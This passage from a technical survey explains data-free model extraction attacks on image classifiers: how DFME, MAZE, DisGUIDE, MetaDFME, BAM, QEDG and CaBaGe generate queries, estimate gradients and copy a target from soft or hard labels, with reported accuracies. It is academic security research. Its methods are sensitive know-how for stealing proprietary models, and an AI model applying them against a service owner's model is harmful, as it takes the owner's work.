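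KL divergence can still work well. MAZE uses it, and so did Micaelli and Storkey, who found that their copies were much less accurate with two related divergences. They explain that KL divergence encourages the copy to give every class some probability, which makes it harder for the generator to cause a large disagreement. *Conditional Pseudo-Supervised Contrast for Data-Free Knowledge Distillation* (2025) uses the same kind of game and still calls KL divergence the common choice, but reports that adding an $\ell_2$ distance helps when there are many classes.

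### Recovering the logits

To use the $\ell_1$ distance, the attacker needs the target's logits, but most services that return scores return probabilities. Taking the logarithm of the softmax formula gives

$$\ln p_i = z_i - \ln \sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}$$

The last term is the same for every class, so the log-probabilities are the logits shifted by an unknown amount that varies by input. DFME removes the shift by subtracting the mean of the log-probabilities. For the probabilities (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), the logarithms are about (−0.36, −1.61, −2.30) and their mean is about −1.42. Subtracting the mean gives about (1.07, −0.19, −0.88), and a softmax turns these back into the original probabilities.

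The recovered logits equal the target's true logits only if the true logits average zero. Truong and colleagues checked three network designs and found averages no larger than about 0.00002. The recovered logits were off by a similarly small amount, while the uncorrected log-probabilities were off by about 4 to 5. Even if a target's logits averaged 100, the recovered ones would still give the same probabilities and boundary. Rounding matters more, because the calculation fails if the service rounds a probability to zero, which has no logarithm. An attacker could substitute a small number for the zero.

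Without the correction, the copy has to reproduce each image's shift as well as the differences between classes. Removing the correction lowered DFME's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 88.1% to 73.2%. On SVHN, a set of house-number photographs labelled with the digits 0 to 9, accuracy fell only from 95.2% to 94.4%.

### Reported results

Truong and colleagues attacked 34-layer residual networks, a common design for image classifiers, and used an 18-layer one as the copy. Kariyappa and colleagues attacked 20-layer residual networks on three data sets and a simpler network on FashionMNIST, a set of clothing pictures. Their copy was always a 22-layer network. GTSRB is a set of traffic-sign photographs. The accuracy ratio is the copy's accuracy divided by the target's.

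| Method | Data set | Queries | Target's accuracy | Copy's accuracy | Accuracy ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DFME | CIFAR-10 | 20 million | 95.5% | 88.1% | 0.92 |
| DFME | SVHN | 2 million | 96.2% | 95.2% | 0.99 |
| MAZE | CIFAR-10 | 30 million | 92.26% | 89.85% | 0.97 |
| MAZE | SVHN | 5 million | 95.25% | 93.85% | 0.99 |
| MAZE | GTSRB | 30 million | 97.43% | 88.31% | 0.91 |
| MAZE | FashionMNIST | 5 million | 91.04% | 81.9% | 0.90 |

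These results are more than five years old, and they don't establish which method is better. With 30 million queries on CIFAR-10, DFME's copy reached 89.9% accuracy, almost exactly the same as MAZE's copy with as many queries, but DFME's target was more accurate. The two groups also used different models as copies, and Truong and colleagues could not reproduce MAZE's CIFAR-10 result.

### From synthetic inputs to real ones

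Both groups trained their copies only on generated images but tested them on real ones. Truong and colleagues saw no similarity between CIFAR-10 photographs and the images their generator produced near the end of the attack. The method therefore works only if correcting the copy on synthetic inputs that cause disagreement also corrects it on real inputs.

If the generator could produce every permitted input and training found the objective's true maximum, no real image could cause more disagreement than the worst generated one. If the largest $\ell_1$ distance were $\varepsilon$, the copy would give the target's label to every input on which the target's highest logit exceeded the second-highest by more than $\varepsilon$. But a real generator can produce only some inputs, and training improves it by small steps that may never find the worst case.

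Fang and colleagues offer a weaker argument. If the generated inputs cause more disagreement than average, their mean disagreement is an upper bound on the mean over the whole input space, so reducing it lowers the bound. This holds only as long as the generator keeps finding such inputs. The bound is also of little use for real photographs, which make up such a tiny part of the input space that the copy could be wrong on all of them with almost no effect on the mean.

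Experiments give better support. Fang and colleagues used several kinds of input to train copies of a single CIFAR-10 classifier that was 95.5% accurate. The copy reached 93.9% accuracy with the classifier's original training images and 93.3% with images from a generator trained on disagreement. Unrelated photographs of street scenes gave 44.5%, and random noise gave 10.1%. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, generated images gave 67.7% and the original images 73.3%. The researchers had white-box access. They also recorded the highest test accuracy during each run, which somewhat inflates the results for all the methods.

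An experiment by Truong and colleagues shows more directly that the search for disagreement makes the images useful. When they randomly reversed the direction of half the generator's training steps, the copy's accuracy on CIFAR-10 never rose above 20%, even though a generator was still producing the queries. SVHN is a weaker test of the premise because random noise alone produced a copy with 84.1% accuracy in another of their experiments. DFME with KL divergence reached only 84.7%.

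Micaelli and Storkey consider one way the premise might fail, which is that the generator could produce inputs from regions where the target had no training data and its answers might be irrelevant to the task. They reply that such answers aren't always irrelevant, because on MNIST a simple copy trained on the target's answers to random noise reached 90% accuracy. On CIFAR-10, networks tend to put nearly all random noise in the same class, which suggests that boundaries are sparser far from real images. The copy can easily learn to give that same answer, so the generator would find little disagreement there.

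The other worry is that the generator might produce only adversarial examples. Micaelli and Storkey observed that their generator did produce such images, but they cite earlier work in which classifiers trained on the features that make adversarial examples possible still recognised real images. So adversarial examples may carry useful information about the task even when the alterations mean nothing to a person.

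Micaelli and Storkey also illustrated the search with a small three-class problem, in which they adjusted individual points directly instead of training a generator. The points started away from the real data and mostly moved along the decision boundaries, where the copy was most likely to be wrong. Some later left the boundaries and reached separate pockets of a class. They report that, on real image classifiers, their copy matched the target more closely near the boundaries than a copy trained on real data did.

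### When disagreement is a poor guide

The largest disagreements are not always the most useful. In the plane example, the disagreement $|x_2 - x_1|$ keeps growing with distance from the diagonal, and the objective doesn't keep queries near either boundary. At (4, 8), the models' logits differ by 4 even though both confidently predict A. DFME's generator limits every pixel to a fixed range, so its images can't move indefinitely far from the boundaries, but they can still be extreme.

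Fang and colleagues found that if the copy learns too slowly, the generator tends to produce abnormal images on which the two models differ enormously. The queries then change abruptly from round to round, and training becomes unstable. *Contrastive Model Inversion for Data-Free Knowledge Distillation* (2021) also warns that inputs with large disagreement may be outliers. It therefore rewards disagreement only while both models give the same label. Once the labels differ, pushing the input further earns no reward, so the input stays near the boundary.

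Inputs near the boundary may also be unrepresentative of real data. *Zero-Shot Knowledge Distillation from a Decision-Based Black-Box Model* (2021) argues that training images usually lie much farther from the boundary than random noise does, because classifiers are trained to separate those images clearly. Its method imitates the training data by pushing random inputs away from the boundary.

A variant of MAZE suggests that many queries chosen only for disagreement are wasted. Kariyappa and colleagues gave the attacker 100 of the target's training images and also trained the generator to produce images resembling them. Reaching an accuracy ratio of 0.90 then took 10 million queries instead of 30 million on CIFAR-10, and 1.25 million instead of 30 million on the traffic signs.

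The method can fail more seriously on text. In *Towards Zero-Shot Knowledge Distillation for Natural Language Processing* (2020), a generator produced inputs for a classifier that judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Without extra measures, the generator only repeated common words, and training it on disagreement made the copy less accurate. The copy reached 56.3% accuracy. Pretraining the generator and adding another term to its loss raised this to 65.1%. The generated text was still nonsense, but it used more varied words.

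## How the feedback reaches the generator

To train the generator, the attacker must know how a change to each of its weights would affect the disagreement between the target model and the copy. The weights $\theta_G$ affect the disagreement $\mathcal{L}$ only through the image $x$ that the generator produces, so the chain rule splits the gradient into two factors:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \theta_G} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial x} \cdot \frac{\partial x}{\partial \theta_G}$$

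The attacker owns the generator and can calculate exactly how changing its weights changes the image. Training the generator also requires information about how the target model's output changes with the image, which a service that only answers queries doesn't reveal. The attacker can either estimate this from extra queries or use a copy in place of the target model. Training the copy itself doesn't require this information, because the target's answer to a given image doesn't depend on the copy's weights.

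### Forward differences

DFME and MAZE estimate the first factor by forward differences. The attacker sends an image to the target model, shifts it slightly in a random direction, sends it again and compares the disagreement in the two cases. With $m$ random directions, the estimate is

$$\hat{\nabla}_x f(x) = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} d \, \frac{f(x + \epsilon u_i) - f(x)}{\epsilon} \, u_i$$

Here $f(x)$ is the disagreement on image $x$, $d$ is the number of values in the image, and $u_i$ is a random direction of length 1. The step size $\epsilon$ is 0.001 in both methods. The fraction measures how steeply the disagreement rises along $u_i$. The factor $d$ compensates for the fact that a random direction captures, on average, only $1/d$ of the gradient.

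In the plane example, where the disagreement is $|x_2 - x_1|$, the true gradient at (1, 2.5) is (−1, 1). Along the direction (0.6, 0.8), the disagreement rises with a slope of 0.2, so the estimate is 2 × 0.2 × (0.6, 0.8), or (0.24, 0.32). Its first component has the wrong sign, but a small step along this estimate still increases the disagreement because $x_2$ rises faster than $x_1$. The perpendicular direction (0.8, −0.6) has a slope of −1.4 and gives (−2.24, 1.68). The two estimates average to the true gradient, (−1, 1).

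Querying along 3,072 perpendicular directions would give an almost exact gradient for a small colour photograph, but it would take 3,073 queries per image. With DFME's 256 images per step, each training step for the generator would use nearly 790,000 queries. A budget of 20 million would run out after 25 steps, even if no queries were used to train the copy.

Estimating the gradient for the generator's weights would be even harder than estimating it for the image, since a generator can have millions of weights. Kariyappa and colleagues therefore estimate the gradient for the image and pass it back through the generator by exact calculation, and DFME does the same. A shifted image might contain pixel values that the service doesn't accept, so both methods shift the values just before the generator's last operation, which squeezes every number into the permitted range.

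### One direction in 3,072 dimensions

DFME normally uses only one random direction per image. The cosine of the angle between two vectors measures how well they line up: it is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. By symmetry, the cosine between a random direction and the gradient has the same distribution as any one coordinate of the random direction. The squares of the 3,072 coordinates add up to 1, so a typical coordinate has a size of about $1/\sqrt{3072}$, or 0.018. Its average absolute value is slightly smaller:

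$$\mathbb{E}\,|\cos| \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi d}} = \sqrt{\frac{2}{3072\,\pi}} \approx 0.014$$

That corresponds to an angle of 89.2 degrees. Ten directions raise the average cosine to about 0.056, and reaching 0.5 would take about 1,000 directions.

A single direction $u$ is enough to tell reliably which way the disagreement increases. If the disagreement falls along $u$, the formula returns a multiple of $-u$, so a small enough step along the estimate always increases the disagreement. This explains why DFME's copy never got above 20% accuracy when Truong and colleagues reversed half of the generator's steps at random, even though reversing an estimate changes neither its length nor the line it lies along.

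Estimates this poor can still train a generator. Forward differences are correct on average, apart from a small error due to the size of the difference step. Over 256 images per training step and thousands of training steps, the other errors point in different directions and tend to cancel, while the small correct part accumulates. Estimates with random signs average to zero, so they have no correct part to accumulate.

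### What the estimates cost

Each additional direction costs one more query per image. If the generator takes $n_G$ training steps per round and the copy takes $n_S$, the share of queries that train the copy is

$$r = \frac{n_S}{n_S + (m+1)\,n_G}$$

DFME uses $n_S = 5$ and $n_G = 1$, which gives 71% at $m = 1$ and 31% at $m = 10$. Truong and colleagues measured how many queries the copy needed to reach 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The number of rounds in the last column follows from these query counts and the batch size of 256.

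| Directions ($m$) | Share of queries for the copy | Queries to reach 85% | Rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 71% | 10.04 million | 5,600 |
| 3 | 56% | 10.02 million | 4,300 |
| 5 | 45% | 16.33 million | 5,800 |
| 8 | 36% | 13.80 million | 3,900 |
| 10 | 31% | 20.00 million | 4,900 |

Going from one direction to ten reduced the number of rounds by only about an eighth, while each round used more than twice as many queries. The near-tie between one and three directions may partly reflect the learning-rate schedule. Both results fall just after 10 million queries, halfway through DFME's usual budget, when the schedule cuts the learning rate, and such a cut often produces a jump in accuracy.

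Kariyappa and colleagues found that the best number of directions depends on the data set. On FashionMNIST and SVHN, fewer directions gave better copies. On the traffic-sign data set, accuracy was higher with five directions than with one or 20. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was higher with ten directions than with 20, but it fell with fewer than ten. DFME nevertheless succeeded with one direction, which may be because the two methods use different losses and optimizers.

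Kariyappa and colleagues also repeated their attack with perfect gradients, which they computed using white-box access to the target. With budgets between 1.25 and 20 million queries, this improved the copies' accuracy by only 3.8% on average, and with 30 million the difference was negligible. So errors in the estimated gradients do little harm, and the main drawback of estimating them is the number of queries it takes.

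### Why hard labels are a problem

Forward differences work only if the target's output changes when the image changes slightly. A soft label changes this way, as long as the service reports enough decimal places, but a hard label changes only if the shift crosses the decision boundary. In the plane example, a shift of 0.001 can change the target's hard label only if the point lies within 0.001 of the line. Everywhere else, the target returns the same label for both queries, so any change in the disagreement comes from the copy alone, and the attacker could have calculated it exactly without any queries. If the shift does cross the boundary, the formula divides a jump by 0.001 and gives a very large estimate.

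*Dual Student Networks for Data-Free Model Stealing* (Beetham, Kardan and colleagues, 2023) adapted DFME to hard labels by changing its loss. Switching from soft to hard labels reduced the copy's accuracy from 88.10% to 68.40% on CIFAR-10 and from 85.17% to 48.91% on FashionMNIST, but only from 95.33% to 93.87% on SVHN. Poor gradients can't account for the whole drop in accuracy, because the copy also learns less from each hard label.

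### A copy in place of the target model

An attacker can calculate a copy's gradients exactly, and doing so takes no queries. In 2022, Sanyal, Addepalli and Babu, in *Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting*, used them to train a generator. Their method, DFMS-HL, doesn't search for disagreement. Its generator has two other goals: its images should resemble a reference collection, as judged by a discriminator, and they should cover all classes equally. For the second goal, the method minimises

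$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{div}} = \sum_{j=1}^{K} \alpha_j \log \alpha_j$$

where $\alpha_j$ is the average probability of class $j$ over a batch of images. With ten classes, the loss is zero if every image certainly belongs to the same class, and about −2.3 if the classes are perfectly balanced.

The class-balance term should ideally use the target model's probabilities, but DFMS-HL uses the copy's. The copy predicts the target's classifications poorly at first and improves as it learns. In a test on a smaller network, the term raised the copy's accuracy by about 6%.

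The reference collection can consist of unrelated photographs or of 50,000 computer drawings of triangles, rectangles, ellipses and circles. With the drawings and 8 million hard-label queries, DFMS-HL's copy was 84.51% accurate on CIFAR-10, against 95.59% for the target. According to Sanyal and colleagues, an earlier hard-label method, *Zero-Shot Knowledge Distillation from a Decision-Based Black-Box Model*, needed 4 billion queries. Beetham and colleagues object that an attack that depends on the drawings is not truly data-free. An attacker can make the drawings without knowing anything about the target's training data, but the drawings steer the generator towards images with simple shapes and backgrounds.

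### Disagreement between two copies

A second copy makes it possible to search for disagreement without the target's gradient. Beetham and colleagues call their version Dual Students. Rosenthal, Enouen and colleagues (2023), in *DisGUIDE*, developed the same idea. The attacker trains two copies, $S_1$ and $S_2$, on the same queries and answers, starting from different random weights. The generator then learns to increase the difference between the two copies' outputs:

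$$\max_{G} \; \lVert S_1(G(z)) - S_2(G(z)) \rVert$$

If the copies differ on an image, they can't both match the target model $T$, so at least one of them has something to learn from the target's answer. The triangle inequality expresses this as a bound:

$$\lVert S_1(x) - S_2(x) \rVert \le \lVert S_1(x) - T(x) \rVert + \lVert S_2(x) - T(x) \rVert$$

A large difference between the copies therefore guarantees a large total error. The total error can also be large when the difference is small, because both copies can be wrong in the same way. In the plane example, suppose one copy calculates the logit for A as $2x_1$ and the other as $1.9x_1 + 0.1x_2$. At (0.5, 3) these are 1 and 1.25, while the target's logit is 3.5. The copies differ by only 0.25, though their errors add up to 4.75 and both predict the wrong class. A generator that searches for differences between the copies gets little reward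 for producing this point.

Rosenthal and colleagues acknowledge that training could get stuck if the copies agreed completely on wrong answers. This never happened in their experiments, and they suggest restarting training if it does. Their test shows that the copies didn't settle on the same wrong answers everywhere, but the copies could still have shared errors in parts of the input space.

This method works with hard labels because the generator's gradient comes from the copies' probabilities, which change smoothly even where the target's label stays the same. The target only labels finished images for the copies to learn from.

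Beetham and colleagues also compared the estimated gradients with the target's true gradients, which require white-box access. With both soft and hard labels, the gradients from Dual Students were closer to the true ones than those from forward differences. Forward differences are a weak baseline, though, because a single random direction gives little information about the gradient.

A round with DFME's settings takes 1,280 queries instead of 1,792 because the generator's step no longer uses any. However, the attacker needs more computing time to train a second copy. Beetham and colleagues compared the methods on CIFAR-10, with a target that was 95.5% accurate, and CIFAR-100, with a target that was 77.99% accurate. For the last row, they trained a finished DFMS copy further with Dual Students, using another million queries.

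| Method | CIFAR-10, soft labels | CIFAR-10, hard labels | CIFAR-100, soft labels | CIFAR-100, hard labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DFME | 88.10% | 68.40% | 26.46% | 6.91% |
| Dual Students | 91.34% | 78.72% | 45.32% | 9.77% |
| DFMS | 88.51% | 79.61% | 44.86% | 35.78% |
| DFMS, then Dual Students | 89.38% | 85.06% | 50.98% | 36.38% |

Dual Students also lost more than 12 percentage points of accuracy on CIFAR-10 when it received hard labels, even though its generator never depended on soft ones. Some of DFME's drop in accuracy must therefore come from the copy's training. The comparison slightly favors Dual Students, because its results average the outputs of its two copies, and averaging two networks usually improves accuracy by itself.

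With 100 classes and hard labels, training the generator on disagreement alone worked poorly. Dual Students reached 9.77% accuracy, while DFMS, which balances the classes, reached 35.78%. Beetham and colleagues point out that nothing in their objective spreads the confusing images evenly across classes. The copies can't learn a class if the generator makes no images for it.

DisGUIDE combines the two goals by adding the class-balance term to the disagreement between copies. With hard labels, its copies reached 87.93% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 8 million queries and 62.04% on CIFAR-100 after 10 million. The CIFAR-100 result is 18 points above what Sanyal and colleagues reported for the same number of queries. With soft labels, DisGUIDE needed an average of 3.13 million queries to match the accuracy DFME reached with 20 million. DisGUIDE also reuses old queries, averages its two copies and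 turns one generated image in eight grey, which added 2.39 points with hard labels. The comparisons with earlier methods therefore don't show how much the second copy contributed.

Fang and colleagues argued that the target's gradient is essential at the start of training, because an untrained copy can't give the generator a useful signal. DisGUIDE's results contradict this, at least when two copies start with different random weights and so disagree from the first round. But early disagreement mostly reflects those random weights, so the first queries may still be inefficient. Thesia and Suthar (2026), in *DiMEx*, call this phase the cold start and estimate that it wastes thousands of queries.

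### Forgetting and replay

Both kinds of feedback keep changing the images the copy learns from, and training on new images can undo what the copy learned from earlier ones. In the plane example, this happens by the second query. The first query, at (0.5, 3), reduced the disagreement there from 2.5 to 1.575. The second, at (2, 0.5), improved the copy's weights overall but raised the disagreement at (0.5, 3) to 1.825.

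A network can forget a whole class in this way. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting and Distribution Mismatch in Knowledge Distillation via Synthetic Data* (2021) gives an example in which a classifier sorts points in the plane into red, green and blue classes. Training on the third round of synthetic points makes the copy forget the green class. The example uses white-box distillation, so the forgetting comes from the changing queries and would happen even with perfect gradients.

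MAZE addresses this problem by replaying stored queries and answers, which remain valid as long as the target model doesn't change. DisGUIDE adopted this method, storing up to a million images and training on three stored batches for every new one. Storing only 50,000 images worked almost as well in Rosenthal and colleagues' soft-label tests. Training on five stored batches instead of three raised accuracy by 0.38 points but lengthened the attack from about 11 hours to 15.

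Replay reduces forgetting but doesn't eliminate it. *Robust and Resource-Efficient Data-Free Knowledge Distillation by Generative Pseudo Replay* (2022) notes that the copy rehearses only part of what it has seen. Other methods change which old images the copy sees, or where they come from. *CaBaGe* (2024), a successor to DisGUIDE, selects stored images to balance the classes and favour difficult examples. It also trains several generators, so that one generator's mistakes don't affect every query. *Momentum Adversarial Distillation* (2022), which concerns white-box distillation, keeps a second generator whose weights are a slowly moving average of the first one's, and trains the copy on images from both.

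### Oscillating accuracy

Changes in the queries can also make the copy's accuracy rise and fall during the attack. Nguyen, Le and Le-Khac (2025), in *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction*, ran DisGUIDE against a CIFAR-10 classifier with hard labels. The copy was 51.43% accurate after 7.4 million queries and 74.10% after 8.8 million, even though the run included replay with a million stored images.

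In data-free extraction, the attacker has no real test images, so they can't regularly measure the copy's accuracy and keep the best version. They could compare the copy with the target on generated images, but high agreement there doesn't guarantee high accuracy on real ones.

MetaDFME, a method by Nguyen and colleagues, is meant to make the generator change less from round to round. It borrows from meta-learning, which looks for a starting point from which a model can adapt to a new task in a few steps. Each round is treated as a new task because the two copies have changed since the previous round.

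The inner loop starts with the base generator's weights $\theta_G$ and takes $p$ gradient steps to increase the disagreement between the copies and balance the classes. The result is an adapted generator with weights $\hat{\theta}_G$, which produces the queries for that round. The outer loop then moves the base generator part of the way towards the adapted one:

$$\theta_G \leftarrow \theta_G + \epsilon\,(\hat{\theta}_G - \theta_G)$$

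In this formula, $\epsilon$ is a learning rate, unrelated to the step size in forward differences. Suppose a weight in the base generator is 0.50, the inner loop changes it to 0.60, and $\epsilon$ is 0.1. The base weight then becomes 0.51, and the next round starts from there. Over later rounds, changes in the same direction accumulate in the base generator, while changes in opposite directions mostly cancel. Nguyen and colleagues intend the base generator to learn what useful queries have in common, so that a few inner steps can supply the rest.

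MetaDFME and DisGUIDE each had 10 million queries on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, received hard labels, and stored the same number of images. The target models were 95.55% accurate on CIFAR-10 and 77.28% accurate on CIFAR-100. The first four rows give the copy's average accuracy within each quarter of the query budget.

| Part of the budget | CIFAR-10, DisGUIDE | CIFAR-10, MetaDFME | CIFAR-100, DisGUIDE | CIFAR-100, MetaDFME |
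| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First quarter | 41.90% | 54.39% | 12.94% | 21.76% |
| Second quarter | 61.20% | 76.37% | 27.39% | 45.35% |
| Third quarter | 73.40% | 81.52% | 38.21% | 53.46% |
| Fourth quarter | 80.94% | 82.95% | 46.47% | 55.54% |
| Final accuracy | 81.82% | 85.24% | 50.21% | 56.42% |

MetaDFME's advantage was largest in the second quarter, at 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 18 on CIFAR-100, so it helps most when the budget is small. On CIFAR-10, it finished 3.42 points ahead, but its lead averaged 2.01 points over the last quarter. The quarterly averages are a better guide because either copy's accuracy may happen to be high or low at the final reading. MetaDFME's accuracy was steadier than DisGUIDE's from the second quarter on. It was less steady in the first quarter on CIFAR-10, which Nguyen and colleagues attribute to the base generator still searching for common features.

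These results show an improvement only over Nguyen and colleagues' own run of DisGUIDE. Rosenthal and colleagues had reported that DisGUIDE reached 87.93% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with fewer queries than MetaDFME used, and 62.04% on CIFAR-100 with the same number. Both figures are higher than MetaDFME's. The two groups scaled the target model's inputs differently, which may account for part of the gap.

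It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from the two loops. With one inner step ($p = 1$), the outer update is an ordinary gradient step with a smaller learning rate, and the method differs from standard training only in using the adapted generator for the queries. In that setting, MetaDFME reached 81.00% on CIFAR-10, slightly less than DisGUIDE. It reached 85.24% with two inner steps and 83.22% with five. These results fit the idea that the improvement comes from the second inner step, but Nguyen and colleagues report that the three accuracy curves differed little during the attack. They also say they don't yet know what the common features are, or whether every data set has them.

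## Queries near the boundary and generators with a head start

The data-free methods described so far choose queries mainly by disagreement, either between the target model and the copy or between two copies. Another approach is to search for the decision boundary directly. In *Efficient Model Extraction via Boundary Sampling*, Biton Dor and Mirsky (2024) argue that a copy trained only on inputs the target classifies confidently can put its boundary in the wrong place.

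### The argument for boundary queries

An attacker learns almost nothing from an answer they could have predicted. The earlier copy, with the boundary $x_1 + x_2 = 3.2$, already predicts the target's hard labels at (0, 0) and (4, 4). The target's boundary is $x_1 + x_2 = 3$, so only a query in the narrow strip between the two lines can show that the copy is wrong.

The argument is weaker for soft labels, because the attacker can calculate the difference between the logits from a probability even far from the boundary. Rounding makes this calculation less precise at a distance, though. If the service rounds to three decimals, the error is at most about 0.002 on the boundary but can be as large as 0.075 at (4, 4), where the probability of A is 0.993.

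The attacker also has to find the boundary. With soft labels, they can look for inputs where the target gives no class a high probability. With hard labels, they can use the copy's boundary as a guide. An input on the copy's boundary is informative even if the target's boundary lies elsewhere, because the copy can't predict which label the target will give it.

But most of a boundary may run through inputs that nobody will submit. Suppose that real inputs in the plane have both features between 0 and 4, while the service accepts anything from −100 to 100. Then only 1.5% of the boundary lies among the real inputs. An attacker can still learn a straight boundary from any part of it, but a neural network's boundary bends, so learning one stretch may not help with another. Photographs fill so little of their input space that the share could be far smaller for them. This is a geometric argument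 rather than a measurement, but it is a reason to test whether boundary queries make copies more accurate on real inputs.

### Searching for the boundary

Thesia and Suthar credit *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2017) with the idea of training a copy on synthetic queries to approximate a deep network's boundary. The paper's technique, Jacobian augmentation, starts from a small set of inputs that the target has labelled. The Jacobian is a table of slopes showing how each of the copy's outputs changes with each input value. The attacker shifts every input in the direction that changes the copy's output for the assigned class fastest, sends the shifted inputs to the target and retrains the copy on the enlarged set. The new inputs fall where the copy's output is changing, which is not necessarily on the boundary.

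Biton Dor and Mirsky's method, BAM, needs neither a starting set nor a generator. It finds low-confidence inputs by an evolutionary search that relies on soft labels:

1. The attacker sends 20,000 random inputs to the target model.
2. They keep the 6,000 inputs with the lowest top probability.
3. They add random noise to each of these about three times, which gives 20,000 new inputs for the next generation.

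The search runs for 30 generations on FashionMNIST and 40 on CIFAR-10. The attacker then trains the copy on all the queries, including those from early generations.

The selection rule favours inputs with a low top probability, so the search drifts towards places where three or more classes meet instead of spreading queries evenly along the boundary. For example, an input with probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 lies on the boundary between two classes, but one with 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33 has a lower top probability. Biton Dor and Mirsky observed this drift and consider it useful because the search travels along boundaries on the way.

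They also tested the claim directly by reversing the rule so that the search kept the inputs with the highest top probability. The third data set in their comparison contains larger photographs of ten monkey species.

| Data set | Queries | Target's accuracy | Copy's accuracy, low-confidence queries | Copy's accuracy, high-confidence queries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FashionMNIST | 0.62 million | 93.1% | 86.27% | 73.88% |
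| CIFAR-10 | 0.82 million | 82.5% | 74.64% | 73.65% |
| Monkey species | 1.41 million | 90.0% | 73.5% | 68.3% |

The advantage is large on FashionMNIST, but on CIFAR-10 it is about the size of the reported margin of error. High-confidence queries also produced better copies during the first few generations. Biton Dor and Mirsky suggest that a few confident examples convey the classes more simply than a few points on the boundary. If so, boundary queries are more useful for refining a copy than for starting one.

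Low-confidence queries helped more with preparing further attacks. On the monkey photographs, 68.7% of the adversarial examples made with the low-confidence copy also fooled the target, compared with 48.2% for the high-confidence copy. On CIFAR-10, the difference was only 1.5 percentage points.

BAM's advantage over other methods is harder to judge. In Biton Dor and Mirsky's comparison, DisGUIDE's copy was only 36% accurate on CIFAR-10, less than half of what Rosenthal and colleagues had reported. The target models differ, but such a large gap suggests that DisGUIDE was not working well in this comparison.

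### Boundary queries with hard labels

Pei, Lyu and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Query Efficient Data Generation towards Data-free Model Stealing*, aim for the copy's boundary, since hard labels don't show how confident the target is. Their method, QEDG, trains a generator to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_G = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{clf}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{harm}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{div}}$$

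The term $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{clf}}$ is low when the copy classifies an image as its assigned class. The boundary term $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{harm}}$ is the variance of the copy's probabilities, which is zero when all classes are equally likely. On its own, it would draw every image to where all the classes meet. The diversity term $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{div}}$ counteracts this by rewarding differences between images of the same class. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ keep the three terms at a similar size.

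QEDG also reuses the target's answers. If the copy and the target agree on an image, the attacker flips or rotates it and trains the copy on the altered image with the same label, without querying the target again. Pei and colleagues found that the target usually gives such altered images the same label. They suggest that the images lie far enough from the target's boundary that small alterations don't change the label.

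With 30,000 queries on CIFAR-10, QEDG's copy was 43.86% accurate. The best earlier method in the comparison reached 39.45% with 50,000 queries. On MNIST, QEDG's copy reached 80.24% accuracy with 5,000 queries. These are very few queries for hard labels, but the CIFAR-10 copy still misclassifies more than half the test images.

Pei and colleagues also removed parts of the method in turn. Their results for CIFAR-10 allow three comparisons with and without the boundary term:

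| Other parts in use | Accuracy without the boundary term | Accuracy with the boundary term |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Diversity term | 40.8% | 38.8% |
| Reuse of answers | 31.9% | 31.2% |
| Both | 41.9% | 43.8% |

The boundary term helped in only one of the three cases, by 1.9 points, and the results come without margins of error. With the boundary term alone, the copy reached 23.1% accuracy. Adding the diversity term raised accuracy by 10 to 16 points in every comparison. On this evidence, making queries differ from one another matters more than placing them near the copy's boundary.

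*GAME* describes an attack for attackers with few samples. It uses a generator that makes images of a requested class and adapts them as the attack proceeds. The attack improved accuracy by 12% in relative terms over the best earlier method, with fewer queries. In the experiments, synthetic samples close to the boundary sped up extraction if they also stayed near the centre of the target's data, which suggests where on the boundary to search. This fits the geometric objection. In the plane, (1.5, 1.5) and (−97, 100) both lie on the target's boundary, but only the first is near the real inputs. An attacker with no real examples needs some other source of knowledge about realistic inputs to tell the two apart.

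### Why a new generator wastes queries

A generator with random weights produces images that resemble noise. The target's outputs hardly vary across these images, so they provide little information for training the copy or estimating gradients by forward differences. Thesia and Suthar attribute this cold start to the target's boundaries being undefined for such images, but a classifier gives every input a label, so that isn't quite right.

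The waste matters mainly to an attacker with a small query budget. Two thousand queries are 0.01% of the 20 million that DFME normally uses on CIFAR-10, but with DFME's settings they are enough for only one round of training.

The method in *CaBaGe* still starts from random weights but chooses its queries more carefully. Eight generators each make an eighth of the images, so if one produces too many of a certain class, the others can compensate. The attacker sends the target 250 of every 1,000 generated images, taking equal numbers from each class according to the copies' predictions. Within a class, the attacker prefers images on which the two copies disagree most. If the generators produce too few images of a class, the attacker fills half of the gap with the remaining images that the copies disagree on most and half with random ones. The attacker doesn't need to know the number of classes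 in advance, because the copies gain a new output whenever the target returns a new label.

With 250,000 hard-label queries, this method copied a CIFAR-10 classifier that was 93.85% accurate. The copy was 26.03% accurate, compared with 18.05% for DisGUIDE's, so both copies were poor. The gains were more useful with soft labels and many more queries. After 10 million queries on CIFAR-100, the copy was 75.96% accurate, close to the target's 77.52%. The method needed only 2.43 million queries to match the accuracy that DisGUIDE reached with 10 million.

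When *CaBaGe* added the selection of balanced, disputed images to balanced replay and several generators, average accuracy rose in seven of 13 tests and fell in six. The complete method beat DisGUIDE with equal replay in ten of the 13, but was about four points worse on one SVHN classifier. The evidence is therefore stronger for balanced replay and several generators than for choosing the most disputed images.

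*CaBaGe* also found that published query counts can be misleading. IDEAL, one of the methods Pei and colleagues compared with theirs, sends flipped and shifted versions of each image to the target but counts them as one query. Each CIFAR image has 162 possible versions. QEDG's altered images don't cause this problem because the attacker never sends them to the target.

### Real photographs instead of a generator

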